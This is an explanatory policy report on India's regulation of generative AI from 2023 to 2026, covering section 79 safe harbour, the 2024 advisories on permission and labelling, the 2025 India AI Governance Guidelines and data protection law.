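# India's approach to governing generative AI and its global significance

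## How India makes rules for online services, and what it has done about AI since 2023

India has no Act of Parliament devoted to artificial intelligence. The central government governs generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request) mostly through a law on online services that Parliament passed in 2000. In April 2023 the government had no plan to legislate on AI, but by October 2026 it had announced that a law was necessary. Between those dates, it told companies to ask permission before releasing some AI models, dropped that demand two weeks later, published voluntary guidelines and then imposed binding duties on AI-generated content.

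Nearly all of this came from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). It prepares bills on digital matters, makes rules under existing Acts, writes to companies about what it expects of them and answers questions on AI in Parliament. Ashwini Vaishnaw has been its minister throughout. Until mid-2024 a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, often spoke for it on AI.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, judged that since 2022 the government had "oscillated between a hands-off approach" and a more interventionist one, and that this had caused some confusion. Part of the confusion is about the legal force of the government's measures, which varies widely. A headline about "new AI rules" in India can refer to any of them.

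### Four kinds of instrument

An Act of Parliament ranks above all other rules for online services in India, except the Constitution. The directly elected Lok Sabha and the Rajya Sabha, which represents the states, must both pass it, and the President must assent. It binds everyone it covers, and anyone who breaks it faces the penalties or liability it sets out. The Supreme Court and the high courts can strike it down only if it violates the Constitution. The Act that has mattered most for AI is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act), India's main statute on online services.

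Parliament usually leaves the details to the central government, which sets them through rules. The responsible ministry publishes these rules in the official gazette, or "notifies" them, as Indian lawyers say. The ministry begins each notification by naming the legal power it is using. In the preamble to *The Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011*, the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, which was then responsible for the subject, cited section 87 of the IT Act, the general power to make rules, and section 79, which covers companies that carry other people's content. MeitY replaced those rules in 2021 with the current IT Rules.

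Rules bind companies much as an Act does, and the parent Act determines the consequences for a company that ignores them. Rules are easier to make than an Act and easier to undo. The government must lay them before both houses of Parliament, which can change or annul them, and they cannot go beyond what the parent Act allows. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an amendment to the IT Rules that would have let a government unit mark online content about the government's business as false.

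An advisory is a letter that a ministry can send at any time, without a gazette notice or Parliament's involvement. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in its account of the 2024 AI advisories that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. A court therefore cannot punish a company merely for ignoring one. Advisories carry weight because of the laws they refer to. MeitY's AI advisories reminded companies of their duties under the IT Rules and warned of prosecution under the IT Act. A company that ignores one risks prosecution if the ministry has read the rules correctly, and also antagonizes the ministry that will write the next rules.

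Guidelines are not binding either. Any ministry or regulator can publish them, and a company that ignores them breaks no law by doing so. They can still be long and specific, which makes them easy to overrate. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions, including India, and records legal force separately from content because voluntary guidance may explain a practice more fully than a statute does but carry no penalty.

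In India, a document with "guidelines" in its title may or may not be law. The IT Rules, whose full title is the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, are law, but the India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released in November 2025, are not.

### Section 79 and safe harbour

Most of MeitY's leverage over online companies comes from section 79 of the IT Act. This section protects certain companies from liability for what other people post, as long as they meet certain conditions, and the government can add to those conditions. Lawyers call this protection safe harbour.

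Suppose a user of a video-sharing site uploads a clip that falsely accuses a named shopkeeper of selling adulterated milk. Defamation is both a civil wrong and a crime in India, so the shopkeeper can sue the user for damages and also seek a prosecution. Whether the site is also liable depends on section 79.

The video site has to be an intermediary, which in Indian law means a service that receives, stores or transmits electronic records for others, or provides a service relating to those records. The site fits this very wide definition. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* lists telecom and internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites as intermediaries, and the Act also names cyber cafes. *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023) notes that the Act, passed in 2000, does not specifically mention social media, and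 that platforms came under it because their business happened to fit the definition.

*Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, as reproduced online by Indian Kanoon, states that an intermediary "shall not be liable for any third party information" that it hosts, whatever other laws provide. Parliament put the exemption into its present form in 2008. If the exemption applies, the user is liable for the video, not the site.

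It applies only if the site either merely gave access to a system that carries or temporarily stores other people's material, or did not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter its contents. A site that stores the video as uploaded and plays it to anyone who asks should qualify. The answer is less clear if the site's software decides whom to show it to, because Parliament wrote these words before software chose so much of what people watch.

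The site must also observe "due diligence" and follow any further guidelines the government prescribes. The IT Rules are based on this condition. Among other things, they require a site to publish terms of use that forbid unlawful content and to appoint an officer to handle complaints.

The site loses the protection if it conspired in the unlawful act or helped to bring it about, for instance by paying the user to make the video. It also loses the protection if it learns that the material is unlawful, or a government agency notifies it, and it does not take the video down quickly. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read the Act's term "actual knowledge" narrowly, to mean knowledge of a court order. An email from the shopkeeper is therefore not enough, however convincing. The complaints officer has to deal with it, but the site may leave the video up and keep its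 protection until a court or an authorised agency tells it to act. Under the IT Rules as MeitY first issued them, the site then had 36 hours to do so. A site that fails in its due diligence under the IT Rules also cannot rely on section 79, even if it knew nothing of the video.

A site that loses safe harbour loses a defence that could have ended the case early. It is not automatically fined, and the shopkeeper would still have to prove that it is liable for defamation. The loss may not matter much for one video, but it is a serious legal risk for a platform with millions of uploads a day, so large platforms have good reason to treat the conditions of section 79 as orders. A ministry that can add to those conditions can therefore change how platforms behave without fining them.

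Critics dislike this feature. The Internet Democracy Project's *Section 79 and the IT Rules* calls the rules made under the section a "worrying move towards the privatisation of censorship". Such critics reason that a company will delete too much if it faces heavy penalties for leaving up one unlawful post and none for deleting a lawful one. *Shreya Singhal* weakened this objection, since a private complaint no longer puts the protection at risk, but the objection still applies because the government can send its own notices and add to the due diligence requirements.

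This scheme is harder to apply to generative AI. If the user had made the milk video with an AI tool and then uploaded it, the hosting site's legal position would be the same, but that of the company that runs the tool would be less certain. The user typed a request, but the tool composed the pictures and words, so it is unclear whether the result is "third party information" or whether the company did "select or modify" it. If section 79 does not cover the company, it has no safe harbour, so the ministry cannot pressure it by threatening to withdraw that protection.

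### The reply of April 2023

The government first set out its position on an AI law on 5 April 2023, a few months after the chatbot ChatGPT had made generative AI widely known. In a written answer to a parliamentary question from Shyam Singh Yadav, a member of the Lok Sabha, Vaishnaw said the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence" in India. Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* reports that Sridhar Vembu, head of the Indian software company Zoho, had urged the government only days earlier to regulate AI, warning that millions of jobs were at risk and that the technology could prove catastrophic for humanity.

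The reasons in the reply were mainly economic. MeitY described AI as a "significant and strategic area" and expected it to have a "kinetic effect" on entrepreneurship and business, according to ETV Bharat's *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country* (2023). The state's role was to provide policies and infrastructure. The ministry pointed to the 2018 national AI strategy and to centres that offered start-ups work space and contacts. A shared computing platform for researchers and start-ups was also under way.

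Vaishnaw acknowledged the risks. The fullest quotation, in CIO Insider's *The Government is not Considering any Law to Regulate the Growth*, lists bias and discrimination in decisions, violations of privacy, a lack of transparency and "questions about responsibility for harm caused by it". In response, he pointed to government agencies' work on standards for responsible AI and a series of papers from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. That is the right kind of answer to bias and opacity, which better engineering practice can reduce, but a weak one on responsibility for harm. Who pays when an AI system injures someone is a legal question that a legislature or court must eventually settle. Vaishnaw explained why he wanted AI to grow, but gave much less reason to think that a law would hinder that growth.

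The statement also did not commit the government to much. Vaishnaw said it was "not considering" a law on AI, which left it free to consider one the following year. He did not exempt AI from India's existing laws, and in the quoted passages he did not promise to avoid advisories or new rules under the IT Act.

Two months later Chandrasekhar said of AI that "we will regulate it through the prism of user harm", and the ministry indicated that it would do so in the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the IT Act. EastMojo's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) calls this a U-turn. The tone did change that sharply, and the new position is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the April statement. But a government can decline to regulate a technology's growth and still regulate the harm it does to users, and much of what India did next is closer to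 that than to a plain reversal.

### From April 2023 to December 2026

The table lists the main steps. For each, the last column gives the underlying view of what the state should do about AI.

| Date | What the government did | Instrument | View of the state's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Told Parliament it was not considering a law on AI | Written reply | Promote AI and leave its growth alone |
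| December 2023 | Reminded platforms of their duties over deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings that falsely appear to show a real person or event) | Advisory | Enforce the duties platforms already have |
| 1 March 2024 | Told companies to obtain permission before releasing untested or unreliable AI models | Advisory | Approve models before the public can use them |
| 15 March 2024 | Dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels | Advisory | Let companies release models, but have them warn users |
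| January 2025 | Published a draft report on AI governance for comment; announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute | Draft report and announcement | Coordinate ministries under existing law and build expertise |
| November 2025 | Released the India AI Governance Guidelines | Guidelines | Rely on existing law and voluntary measures |
| February 2026 | Amended the IT Rules to cover AI-generated content | Rules | Bind platforms to label and remove content |
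| October 2026 | Promised a consultation paper, then said that AI needs a law | Ministerial statements | Legislate for AI itself |
| December 2026 | Had still not published the paper on 6 December | None | Legislate, with the content still open |

The most intrusive proposal, that companies should need the state's permission to release a model, came in a non-binding advisory. The duties of February 2026 are narrower but binding, because MeitY issued them as rules. Rules need a parent Act, however, and the IT Act deals with intermediaries and electronic records and has no provision on AI models as such. This partly explains why India's first binding measure on generative AI concerned content on platforms rather than the building or testing of models. The ministry would probably need a new statute to impose a general duty on developers.

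The government gradually became more open to an AI statute, mostly in response to questions from members of Parliament. CeRAI's *Indian MPs are also curious about AI* counted about 80 to 100 questions on AI in the winter session of 2024. One question, recorded in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), was whether the government planned a law and, if not, why not. Vaishnaw's written answer began with the slogan "AI for All". Five days later, he told the Lok Sabha that the government was "open to the idea" of a law but that it would take a "lot of consensus", as The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024) reports. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the ministry's senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, was saying that existing laws had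 dealt with the first problems AI raised but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks changed.

On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw promised a "regulation-focused consultation paper" on safety within a month and added that legislation alone could not govern AI. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he called for a "techno-legal solution", the government's term for building legal requirements into the design of technical systems. On 23 October he went further and said the risks of AI had crossed a threshold at which India should have a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The paper was now due in the "coming weeks". It had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models in connection with the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites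 developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

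## The 2024 demand for government permission before release

India has tried only once to make companies get government permission before releasing an unreliable AI model. MeitY made the demand in an advisory on 1 March 2024 and withdrew it on 15 March. India, like most countries, already requires a regulator to approve new medicines before companies can sell them. The debate that March was about whether prior approval also suits chatbots, and whether a ministry can require it through an advisory.

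### Deepfakes, Gemini and a coming election

The demand grew out of a campaign against deepfakes. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) reports that in November 2023 MeitY asked the largest social media companies to take down a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint from the person it harmed. On 26 December it sent a longer advisory to all intermediaries. Chandrasekhar listed its contents in a written answer to the upper house of Parliament, *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The advisory told platforms to find and remove impersonations, including deepfakes, to let people report them easily from within an app, and to remind users of the prohibited kinds of content at every login. A company that failed in these duties would lose its safe harbour "automatically".

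Most of this restated existing law. The IT Rules already prohibited misinformation and impersonation, and required platforms to act on complaints from the person impersonated. The login reminders went further, since the rules then required a reminder only once a year. In another Rajya Sabha (2024) answer a week later, MeitY said it was regularly monitoring compliance with the December advisory.

Later that February, the dispute shifted from users' posts to a model's output. A journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that Modi was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", the South China Morning Post reports. The journalist's screenshots showed no similar answer to the same question about Donald Trump or Volodymyr Zelensky. Chandrasekhar said the reply directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) of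 the IT Rules, which lists prohibited kinds of content, and "several provisions of the Criminal code", according to Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024). Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on politics and current events. MeitY's advisory a week later used the word "unreliable".

Chandrasekhar's legal claim was doubtful. Rule 3(1)(b) is about what an intermediary's users put on its service, and no user wrote Gemini's answer. The IT Rules also do not expressly count AI models as intermediaries or publishers, as the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) points out. The government has still not settled the question. In July 2026, the government told Parliament that whether an AI service is an intermediary depends on what the service does, according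 to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

A general election was due to begin in April 2024, and the Internet Governance Project saw the advisory as part of closer scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the vote. Krutrim, a recently launched Indian chatbot, also gave users inaccurate and invented answers but drew much less attention. This one comparison cannot establish a motive, but it suggests that the government objected to the subject of Gemini's answer at least as much as to its unreliability.

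MeitY could issue an advisory before the election, while the other instruments it was preparing would take longer. In January 2024 it had indicated it might amend the IT Rules to cover AI models if the Digital India Act took too long, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a law firm's comparison of the two March advisories.

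### The advisory of 1 March and its replacement

MeitY's advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), is a two-page letter to "all intermediaries / platforms". MeitY began by complaining that companies were neglecting their duties under the IT Rules. It then applied an existing duty to AI, asking companies to ensure that no AI model used on or through their services let users share content that the rules prohibit.

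Under the next clause, which was new, companies were not to "permit any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process", whether through AI or otherwise. AZB & Partners note that MeitY did not explain what it meant by bias or discrimination, and that the IT Rules do not specifically list such content as unlawful. After the Gemini dispute, a company could reasonably fear that the clause covered an unwelcome answer about a politician.

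The permission clause applied to "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software and algorithms. A company could make these available to users "on Indian Internet" only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India", and only after labelling their output as possibly wrong. MeitY added that companies "may" give the same warning through a consent pop-up, which users must accept before continuing. MeitY did not say where to apply for permission, what evidence to send, how long a decision would take or on what grounds it might refuse.

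MeitY also wanted companies to warn users in their terms of service that they could lose their accounts or be punished for sharing unlawful material. If a company's tool made or altered text, sound or images that could "potentially" serve as misinformation or a deepfake, the company was to attach a label or permanent identifier that would allow the content to be traced to the tool, the company or the person who first made it. The word "potentially" makes this requirement very broad, because almost any realistic picture could mislead someone.

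The letter ended with a warning of prosecution for breaches of the IT Act or the IT Rules. MeitY asked companies to comply at once and to send it an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days.

Two weeks later MeitY replaced the letter with another. The table compares them.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Required | Dropped |
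| Status report to MeitY | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
| Label warning that output may be wrong | Required in addition to permission | Kept, now the main condition for release |
| Consent pop-up | Suggested | Kept |
| Unlawful content | Companies to prevent breaches of the IT Rules and IT Act | Widened to all other laws in force |
| Bias and electoral integrity | Companies to prevent both bias and threats to elections | Kept |
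| Label or metadata on possible misinformation and deepfakes | Required | Kept |

MeitY therefore gave up its own role in releases but kept nearly all its demands on companies. It also expanded the labelling clause, which in the 15 March version quoted by Inc42 covers "further development on such models" and so seems to apply to companies that build products on someone else's model. The second letter went to eight large services, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google (for Gemini) and Microsoft (for OpenAI's models). The Indian developers Krutrim and Sarvam AI did not receive it.

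### The ministers' case for asking first

On 4 March, Chandrasekhar defended the demand on X. He wrote that the advice was for those putting "lab level /undertested AI platforms onto public Internet", who should know that "platforms have clear existing obligations under IT and criminal law". He said the best protection was to use labels and explicit consent and, for a major platform, to "take permission from govt before you deploy error prone platforms".

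On this account, permission is a kind of insurance. A company that releases a faulty model already risks prosecution or a lawsuit if the model produces something unlawful. A label lowers that risk by warning users, and permission is supposed to lower it further because the government can hardly object to a release it agreed to. *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a note by JSA, another Indian law firm, reports that both ministers described compliance as voluntary and as a way to avoid legal action by consumers.

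The election gave the ministers a better argument than insurance. Remedies after the event work badly in a campaign because a false statement about a candidate or a polling date can reach millions of people within a day, and a court that rules on it months later cannot rerun the vote. A large platform can also add a chatbot to an app that much of the electorate already uses, so a faulty model can reach many voters before anyone notices its faults. Google had conceded that Gemini was unreliable on politics. It is not absurd to ask a company, a few weeks before a national vote, to hold back a product in the one area where the company will not vouch for it.

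This is a good argument for checking models before release, but MeitY named no test that a model had to pass, and the government did not announce its AI Safety Institute until ten months later. China also makes providers of public chatbots file with the authorities, but it has written requirements for what they must submit. Even a competent examiner could try only a small sample of the questions that users might ask. The examiner would also have worked for the government whose leader Gemini had just offended, so companies would have had a strong reason to make their models flatter the government or avoid politics. That danger seems to me more serious than the delay to products, which drew most of the protest at the time.

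### Whom the ministers said they meant

The letter applied to intermediaries and platforms of every size. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote that it applied only to "significant platforms" and that start-ups did not need permission. Vaishnaw said the same day that it was for significant social media intermediaries, a category that the IT Rules do define. datenschutz notizen's *A Tale of Two Advisories* gives the threshold as more than 5 million registered users in India.

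Vaishnaw's version was clearer but fitted the problem poorly. The category covers services whose main purpose is to let users interact with one another. A chatbot that answers one person at a time does not obviously belong to it, however many users it has. Taken literally, the clarification could have exempted a stand-alone version of the product that started the dispute.

It was also unclear whether companies could rely on the clarifications. IAPP notes that Chandrasekhar posted them on a personal account and that they did not match the official text. MeitY could have included them in its new advisory of 15 March, but AZB & Partners found none of them there. The new advisory again addressed all "intermediaries" and "platforms", although MeitY sent it to only eight services. Neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules defines "platform".

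### Authority, definitions and cost

Lawyers objected mainly that the ministry had no power to make the demand. Sinha observes that the letter cites no law that would let MeitY insist on prior approval, and that an advisory can only explain existing duties. The letter's title names the IT Act and the IT Rules, but neither requires permission to release software. At the time, 17 petitions challenging the validity of the rules were before various courts.

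The government replied that the letter was not binding and added nothing to existing law. This probably answers the charge of illegality, since a ministry may give advice, but it leaves the demand with little force, because companies could decline to ask for permission. If permission was a form of insurance, the ministry needed a legal power to provide it, and Sinha asks which law allows the government to give extra protection to a platform that is breaking the law. Section 79 of the IT Act contains no exemption for companies with a minister's approval, so someone defamed by a chatbot could still have sued, and the company could not have used the ministry's letter as a defence.

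The wording was also vague. Indian law does not define "under-tested" or "unreliable", and Sinha adds that neither term has a settled meaning in the scientific literature. Every large language model sometimes makes things up, so on a plain reading they were all unreliable and needed permission. Chandrasekhar's explanations used the phrases "lab level" and "error prone", which are no more precise.

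MeitY kept both undefined words in its 15 March revision, but they now mattered much less. A company unsure whether its model counted as unreliable could add a warning anyway, with little effort. Under the earlier version, it had needed to know in advance whether the word applied, because an unreliable model meant waiting an unknown length of time for an official's decision. The revision therefore dealt with this objection fairly well without defining the words, but it did not help with the equally vague clause on bias, because a label does not remedy bias.

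Start-up founders objected mainly to the cost. They argued that only giant corporations could afford the extra testing and the approval process, so the rule would let the companies it was meant to restrain take over the market. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the rule a "bad move by India", according to Inc42. Pratik Desai, whose company Kissan AI offers farming advice, called it demotivating. Others warned of a new "license-raj", a name for the system of industrial permits that India largely dismantled in 1991.

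The government responded by exempting start-ups. If start-ups could rely on the exemption, it would reverse the founders' argument, because only their largest competitors would bear the burden. But many start-ups build on those competitors' models, and would have had to wait whenever Google or Microsoft waited. The exemption also weakens the case for requiring permission at all. As the Internet Governance Project argues, a rule based on size does not address the harm, and Krutrim had just shown that a newcomer's model can be as unreliable as Google's.

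Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, views the episode more favorably and sees the reversal as evidence of agility. This is partly right, since Parliament would have had to remove the demand if it had been in a statute. But the speed also had a drawback, because MeitY consulted nobody on the text and companies learned what it meant from a series of posts and interviews.

### Whether companies have to obey an advisory

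The two weeks provide almost no evidence on whether companies would have asked for permission. The status reports were due on 16 March, and MeitY dropped the requirement the day before. Google limited Gemini's answers about elections that month, but it also planned to do so in other countries, so the advisory cannot have been the only reason.

Sources differ on how platforms treat advisories in general. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reports that platforms could contest them or delay acting on them without any clearly defined legal consequence. Mondaq's *From Safe Harbour to Command-and-Control*, a legal commentary, says platforms that complied were managing a risk, since no provision made compliance a condition of safe harbour. Both can be true if companies comply when a request costs little or restates the law, and resist when it is expensive and goes beyond the law. If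 so, platforms in 2024 were reasonably likely to follow the labelling requirement and unlikely to follow the permission requirement, although neither source gives figures on compliance.

MeitY has since made part of the 2024 advisories binding. Its February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules requires labels and metadata on AI-generated content, much like those MeitY had sought in the advisories, but does not revive the demand for government permission before release.

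On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed giving its advisories legal force. Its draft, published with MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), would add a Rule 3(4) to the IT Rules, requiring intermediaries to comply with any written advisory, clarification, guideline or similar document from the ministry about how to carry out their duties under that part of the rules. Compliance would be part of the due diligence required for safe harbour. Each document would have to state its legal basis and whom it covers, and be consistent with the Act and the rules. MeitY called the changes "clarificatory and procedural".

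The letter of 1 March 2024 would probably have failed these conditions. MeitY cited no provision for the permission requirement, and it is hard to argue that such a requirement carries out rules that do not mention it. But a company would have had to make that argument in court and risk losing its safe harbour. Many would have found it safer to apply for permission. ThePrint notes that the draft does not require a judge to review an advisory before it takes effect.

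Civil society groups oppose the draft for this reason. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* argues that the draft "collapses the distinction between a lawful order and an administrative preference" and would lead platforms to remove too much content. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) objects that platforms, which now answer to court orders and government notifications, would also have to follow a wide range of executive documents. The draft's conditions partly answer these objections and would improve on the practice of 2024 if MeitY observed them, but the ministry could still add to companies' duties without publishing a draft or laying anything before Parliament.

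In August 2026, an official said MeitY might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). By early December, there were no reports that it had done so.

The ministry has kept sending advisories in the meantime. Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the ministry asked platforms to act quickly on misleading content during protests and to add labels and context. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) covers its latest advisory, which asks platforms to show users the government takedown notices that affect them, along with the alleged violation. As long as Rule 3(4) remains a draft, this advisory creates no more of a legal duty to show the notices than the March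 2024 advisory created to seek permission.

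## The case that existing law and voluntary measures are enough

The government dropped the permission requirement in March 2024 and took twenty months to settle on an alternative, the India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. The guidelines, written by a committee, advise the government to use existing laws, leave enforcement to each sector's regulator and also ask companies for voluntary measures. They remain the fullest official argument against a separate AI law, even though Vaishnaw said in October 2026 that India should have one.

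### From the January 2025 draft to the final text

The work began in 2023, when the government formed an advisory group on AI under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee of the group wrote a draft report, which MeitY published for comment in January 2025. Government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee to review them and write the final version (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025). Its chairman was Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras who had served on the subcommittee.

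The Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) lists the other members, who included several officials, a law firm partner, a Microsoft researcher and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank for the Indian software industry, but nobody from a consumer or digital rights group. The committee did not break down the submissions in the Guidelines, so readers cannot tell how many respondents wanted a statute or how the committee answered them.

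### Why regulate uses and not models

The committee wants India to govern the applications of AI and leave "the underlying technology itself" alone. The best reason for this is that the harm a model can do depends on its use. The same language model can draft a wedding speech and help a bank decide who gets a loan. A rule for the model that was strict enough for lending would burden speechwriting for no benefit, while a looser one would protect borrowers too little. A rule for lending avoids this problem. The banking regulator can already inspect and penalise banks, and it knows what an unfair loan decision looks like, whether a clerk or a model made it.

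Many existing laws also apply regardless of the method an offender uses. Fraud is a crime whether the swindler uses a forged letter or a cloned voice. A separate AI statute could duplicate such laws, or conflict with them and leave companies unsure which to follow. In December 2025, MeitY's S. Krishnan said India was already "a country with many laws" and should add one for AI only if "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025).

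Another argument for waiting is that India has little systematic evidence on how AI harms people there, and the committee wants to collect it before classifying risks. A statute written before then would have to rely on foreign experience or guesswork, and only Parliament could correct its mistakes. The Guidelines note that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may already require new thinking about governance, so a law drafted in 2023 with chatbots in mind might have needed rewriting within two years.

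The last argument is that delay would deprive India of useful AI services. The committee points to services that work by voice and in several languages, and to uses in farming, health care and education. A farmer who cannot read English has fewer alternatives to such a service than an office worker in London has to a chatbot. If compliance costs keep the service off the market, the farmer bears much of the loss, which no regulator will record as a harm.

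This thinking underlies the committee's principle of "innovation over restraint", which favours responsible innovation over caution when the two are otherwise evenly balanced. The principle is a tie-breaker that applies only to innovation that is already "responsible", so critics and supporters can both overstate its importance. Other things are rarely equal, so it settles few disputes, but it does put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. The committee therefore tells regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary. MeitY's failure to define an "unreliable" model in March 2024 is a good argument for that advice.

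The case is strongest where AI enters an activity that the state already supervises, and weaker for risks that come from the model itself. A flaw in a widely used model may turn up in banks, hospitals and schools at once, and each regulator will see only its own part of the problem. Whether regulating how AI is used is enough therefore depends largely on how many serious risks come from the models themselves.

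### How the framework is meant to work

The committee set out seven principles, which it calls sutras (Sanskrit for short rules): trust; putting people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that users can understand; and safety, resilience and sustainability. It grouped its recommendations under six pillars: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions.

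The pillars on infrastructure and capacity building promote AI. By August 2025 the government was offering start-ups and researchers subsidised access to more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. The committee also proposes tax rebates and loans to help small businesses adopt AI. It counts this support as governance partly because safety work needs the same resources. For example, a developer needs representative Indian data and computing power to test whether a model treats Indian users fairly.

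The committee proposes "graded liability", under which a company's responsibility would depend on what it did, how much risk it could foresee and how much care it took. Suppose a hospital's AI tool for reading chest scans misses a tumour. The developer would carry less of the blame if it had tested the tool on Indian patients and disclosed its weaknesses. More of the blame would shift to the hospital if the patient was a child and the hospital had ignored a warning that the tool performs badly on children. The proposal is sensible, but it is only a direction for future rules. The committee does not say how to weigh the three factors, and judges do not have to follow the Guidelines.

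Most of the other safeguards begin as voluntary measures. A company with a low-risk product might publish a report on its risks and give users a way to complain, while one in health or finance would be expected to do more. The committee suggests four rewards for companies that take part:

- access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company can test a product with some legal immunity if it publishes what it tested and what went wrong
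- public certification, a rating or a government endorsement
- technical help and toolkits
- venture capital directed towards responsible firms

The committee also expects pressure from auditors, competitors, civil society and parliamentary committees. Companies' experience would then provide evidence for binding rules. "As the industry matures", it writes, some voluntary measures may become mandatory minimum requirements, which sector regulators would enforce.

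The prospect of binding rules could persuade companies to behave well, but only if they believe the rules will come. The committee names no date, level of harm or rate of non-compliance that would trigger them. Rewards such as a certificate or an introduction to investors could also matter a great deal to a start-up in Bengaluru, but Google and OpenAI, whose chatbots reach far more Indians, need neither.

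### Testing the claim on three harms

The committee's central legal claim is that existing laws can deal with "many of the risks" of AI. An annex to the Guidelines matches particular harms to statutes. The claim is much stronger for some harms than for others.

Suppose a swindler makes a deepfake video in which a famous actor appears to recommend a fake investment scheme. Section 66D of the IT Act punishes using a computer to cheat by impersonation. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that Parliament passed in 2023, also covers forgery, cheating by impersonation and defamation. Prosecutors do not have to show how the swindler made the video, so the law needs no amendment to cover the use of AI.

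Judges have also acted without an AI statute. In April 2026 the Bombay High Court indicated that it would order the removal of deepfake videos and voice clones of the actor Kartik Aaryan, even though some of the people responsible were unknown. Six days later the Delhi High Court restrained people from using AI to exploit the likeness of the actor Allu Arjun. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Nadkarni sees these cases as evidence that judges are growing comfortable with applying existing law to AI.

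Both men could afford to go to a high court quickly. A student whose classmates circulate a fake video of her also has legal remedies, but she may depend on a local police station that cannot trace the file. The committee recognised this problem and recommended training the police. It also called deepfakes a "growing menace" that required immediate action, and three months later MeitY used rules under the IT Act to add binding duties to label and remove AI-generated content. The episode supports the view that India could manage without a new statute, but it doesn't support the claim that existing obligations were enough.

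The committee relies on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) to address the training of AI on personal data without consent. Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha in December 2025 that the Act covers AI apps and models (Lokmat Times, *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law*, 2025). He said anyone using a citizen's personal data would have to obtain consent, define the purpose clearly, collect no more than necessary and respect a right to be forgotten.

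These duties are not yet in force. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, but the government issued the rules needed to operate it only in mid-November 2025, about a week after MeitY released the Guidelines. The government established the Data Protection Board at once, but delayed the provisions on registering consent managers by a year and gave companies until May 2027 to meet most of their duties. The committee therefore cited a law that nobody could yet rely on as an example of existing protection. Until the new duties begin, the main alternative is section 43A of the IT Act, which provides compensation when a company's negligent security for sensitive data causes a loss. That section applies much more readily to a leaked medical record than to a photograph in a training set.

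The Act also has a large exception for personal data that people have themselves made public. If a woman posts holiday pictures on an open account, a developer can argue that it may train on them without asking her. If a clinic leaks her medical file, the exception does not apply, because she did not publish the file. Much of the material that developers collect from the web lies between these cases, such as a friend's post about her. The committee lists the scope of the exception as unsettled, as well as whether a developer can state a specific purpose for data that will train a general-purpose model. Even when the Act's duties apply, penalties will go to the state, not to the person whose data the company misused.

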